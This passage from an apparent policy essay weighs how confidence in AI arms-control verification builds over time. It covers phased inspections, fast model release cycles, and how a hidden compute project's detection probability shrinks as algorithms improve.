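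Gradual implementation answers part of this objection, as long as inspectors' access widens over time. A state that waits to cheat would then face the strongest checks when it had planned to start. It would also have given up years of possible gains from cheating, and the other side would have had years of real compliance. But the waiting state can use that time to train engineers and build legal data centres. Inspectors who find no violations can't distinguish this preparation from ordinary commercial growth, so the other side would still need its own plans for responding to a sudden breakout.

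The most serious problem with building reassurance over time is how fast AI changes. The Group of Scientific Experts had two decades, and New START inherited the experience of START, but AI developers release new models every few months. A clean record also goes out of date when the violation changes. Suppose better algorithms let a hidden project use fewer chips each year, so that the annual chance of catching it starts at 30 per cent and halves every year. Ten clean years would then reduce a 20 per cent suspicion that the project exists only to 11.3 per cent, with almost all of the reduction in the first few years.

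Supporters can reply that confidence depends on the number of independent checks, which can happen more than once a year. Sensors in a declared data centre could provide useful evidence every day, so two governments might become fairly confident about each other's declared sites within months. But evidence about hidden sites comes mainly from intelligence and people willing to talk, and repeating the same satellite search every week would add little. A 30 per cent chance of detection over a year is only about 3 per cent a month.

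Baker and colleagues also point out that shocks can produce cooperation quickly, even between rivals, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. A government frightened by an AI disaster might accept checks it had refused for years, and earlier pilots and joint trials would mean that some were ready to install. But it would have to rely on those checks before they had built up any record of the other side's behaviour.
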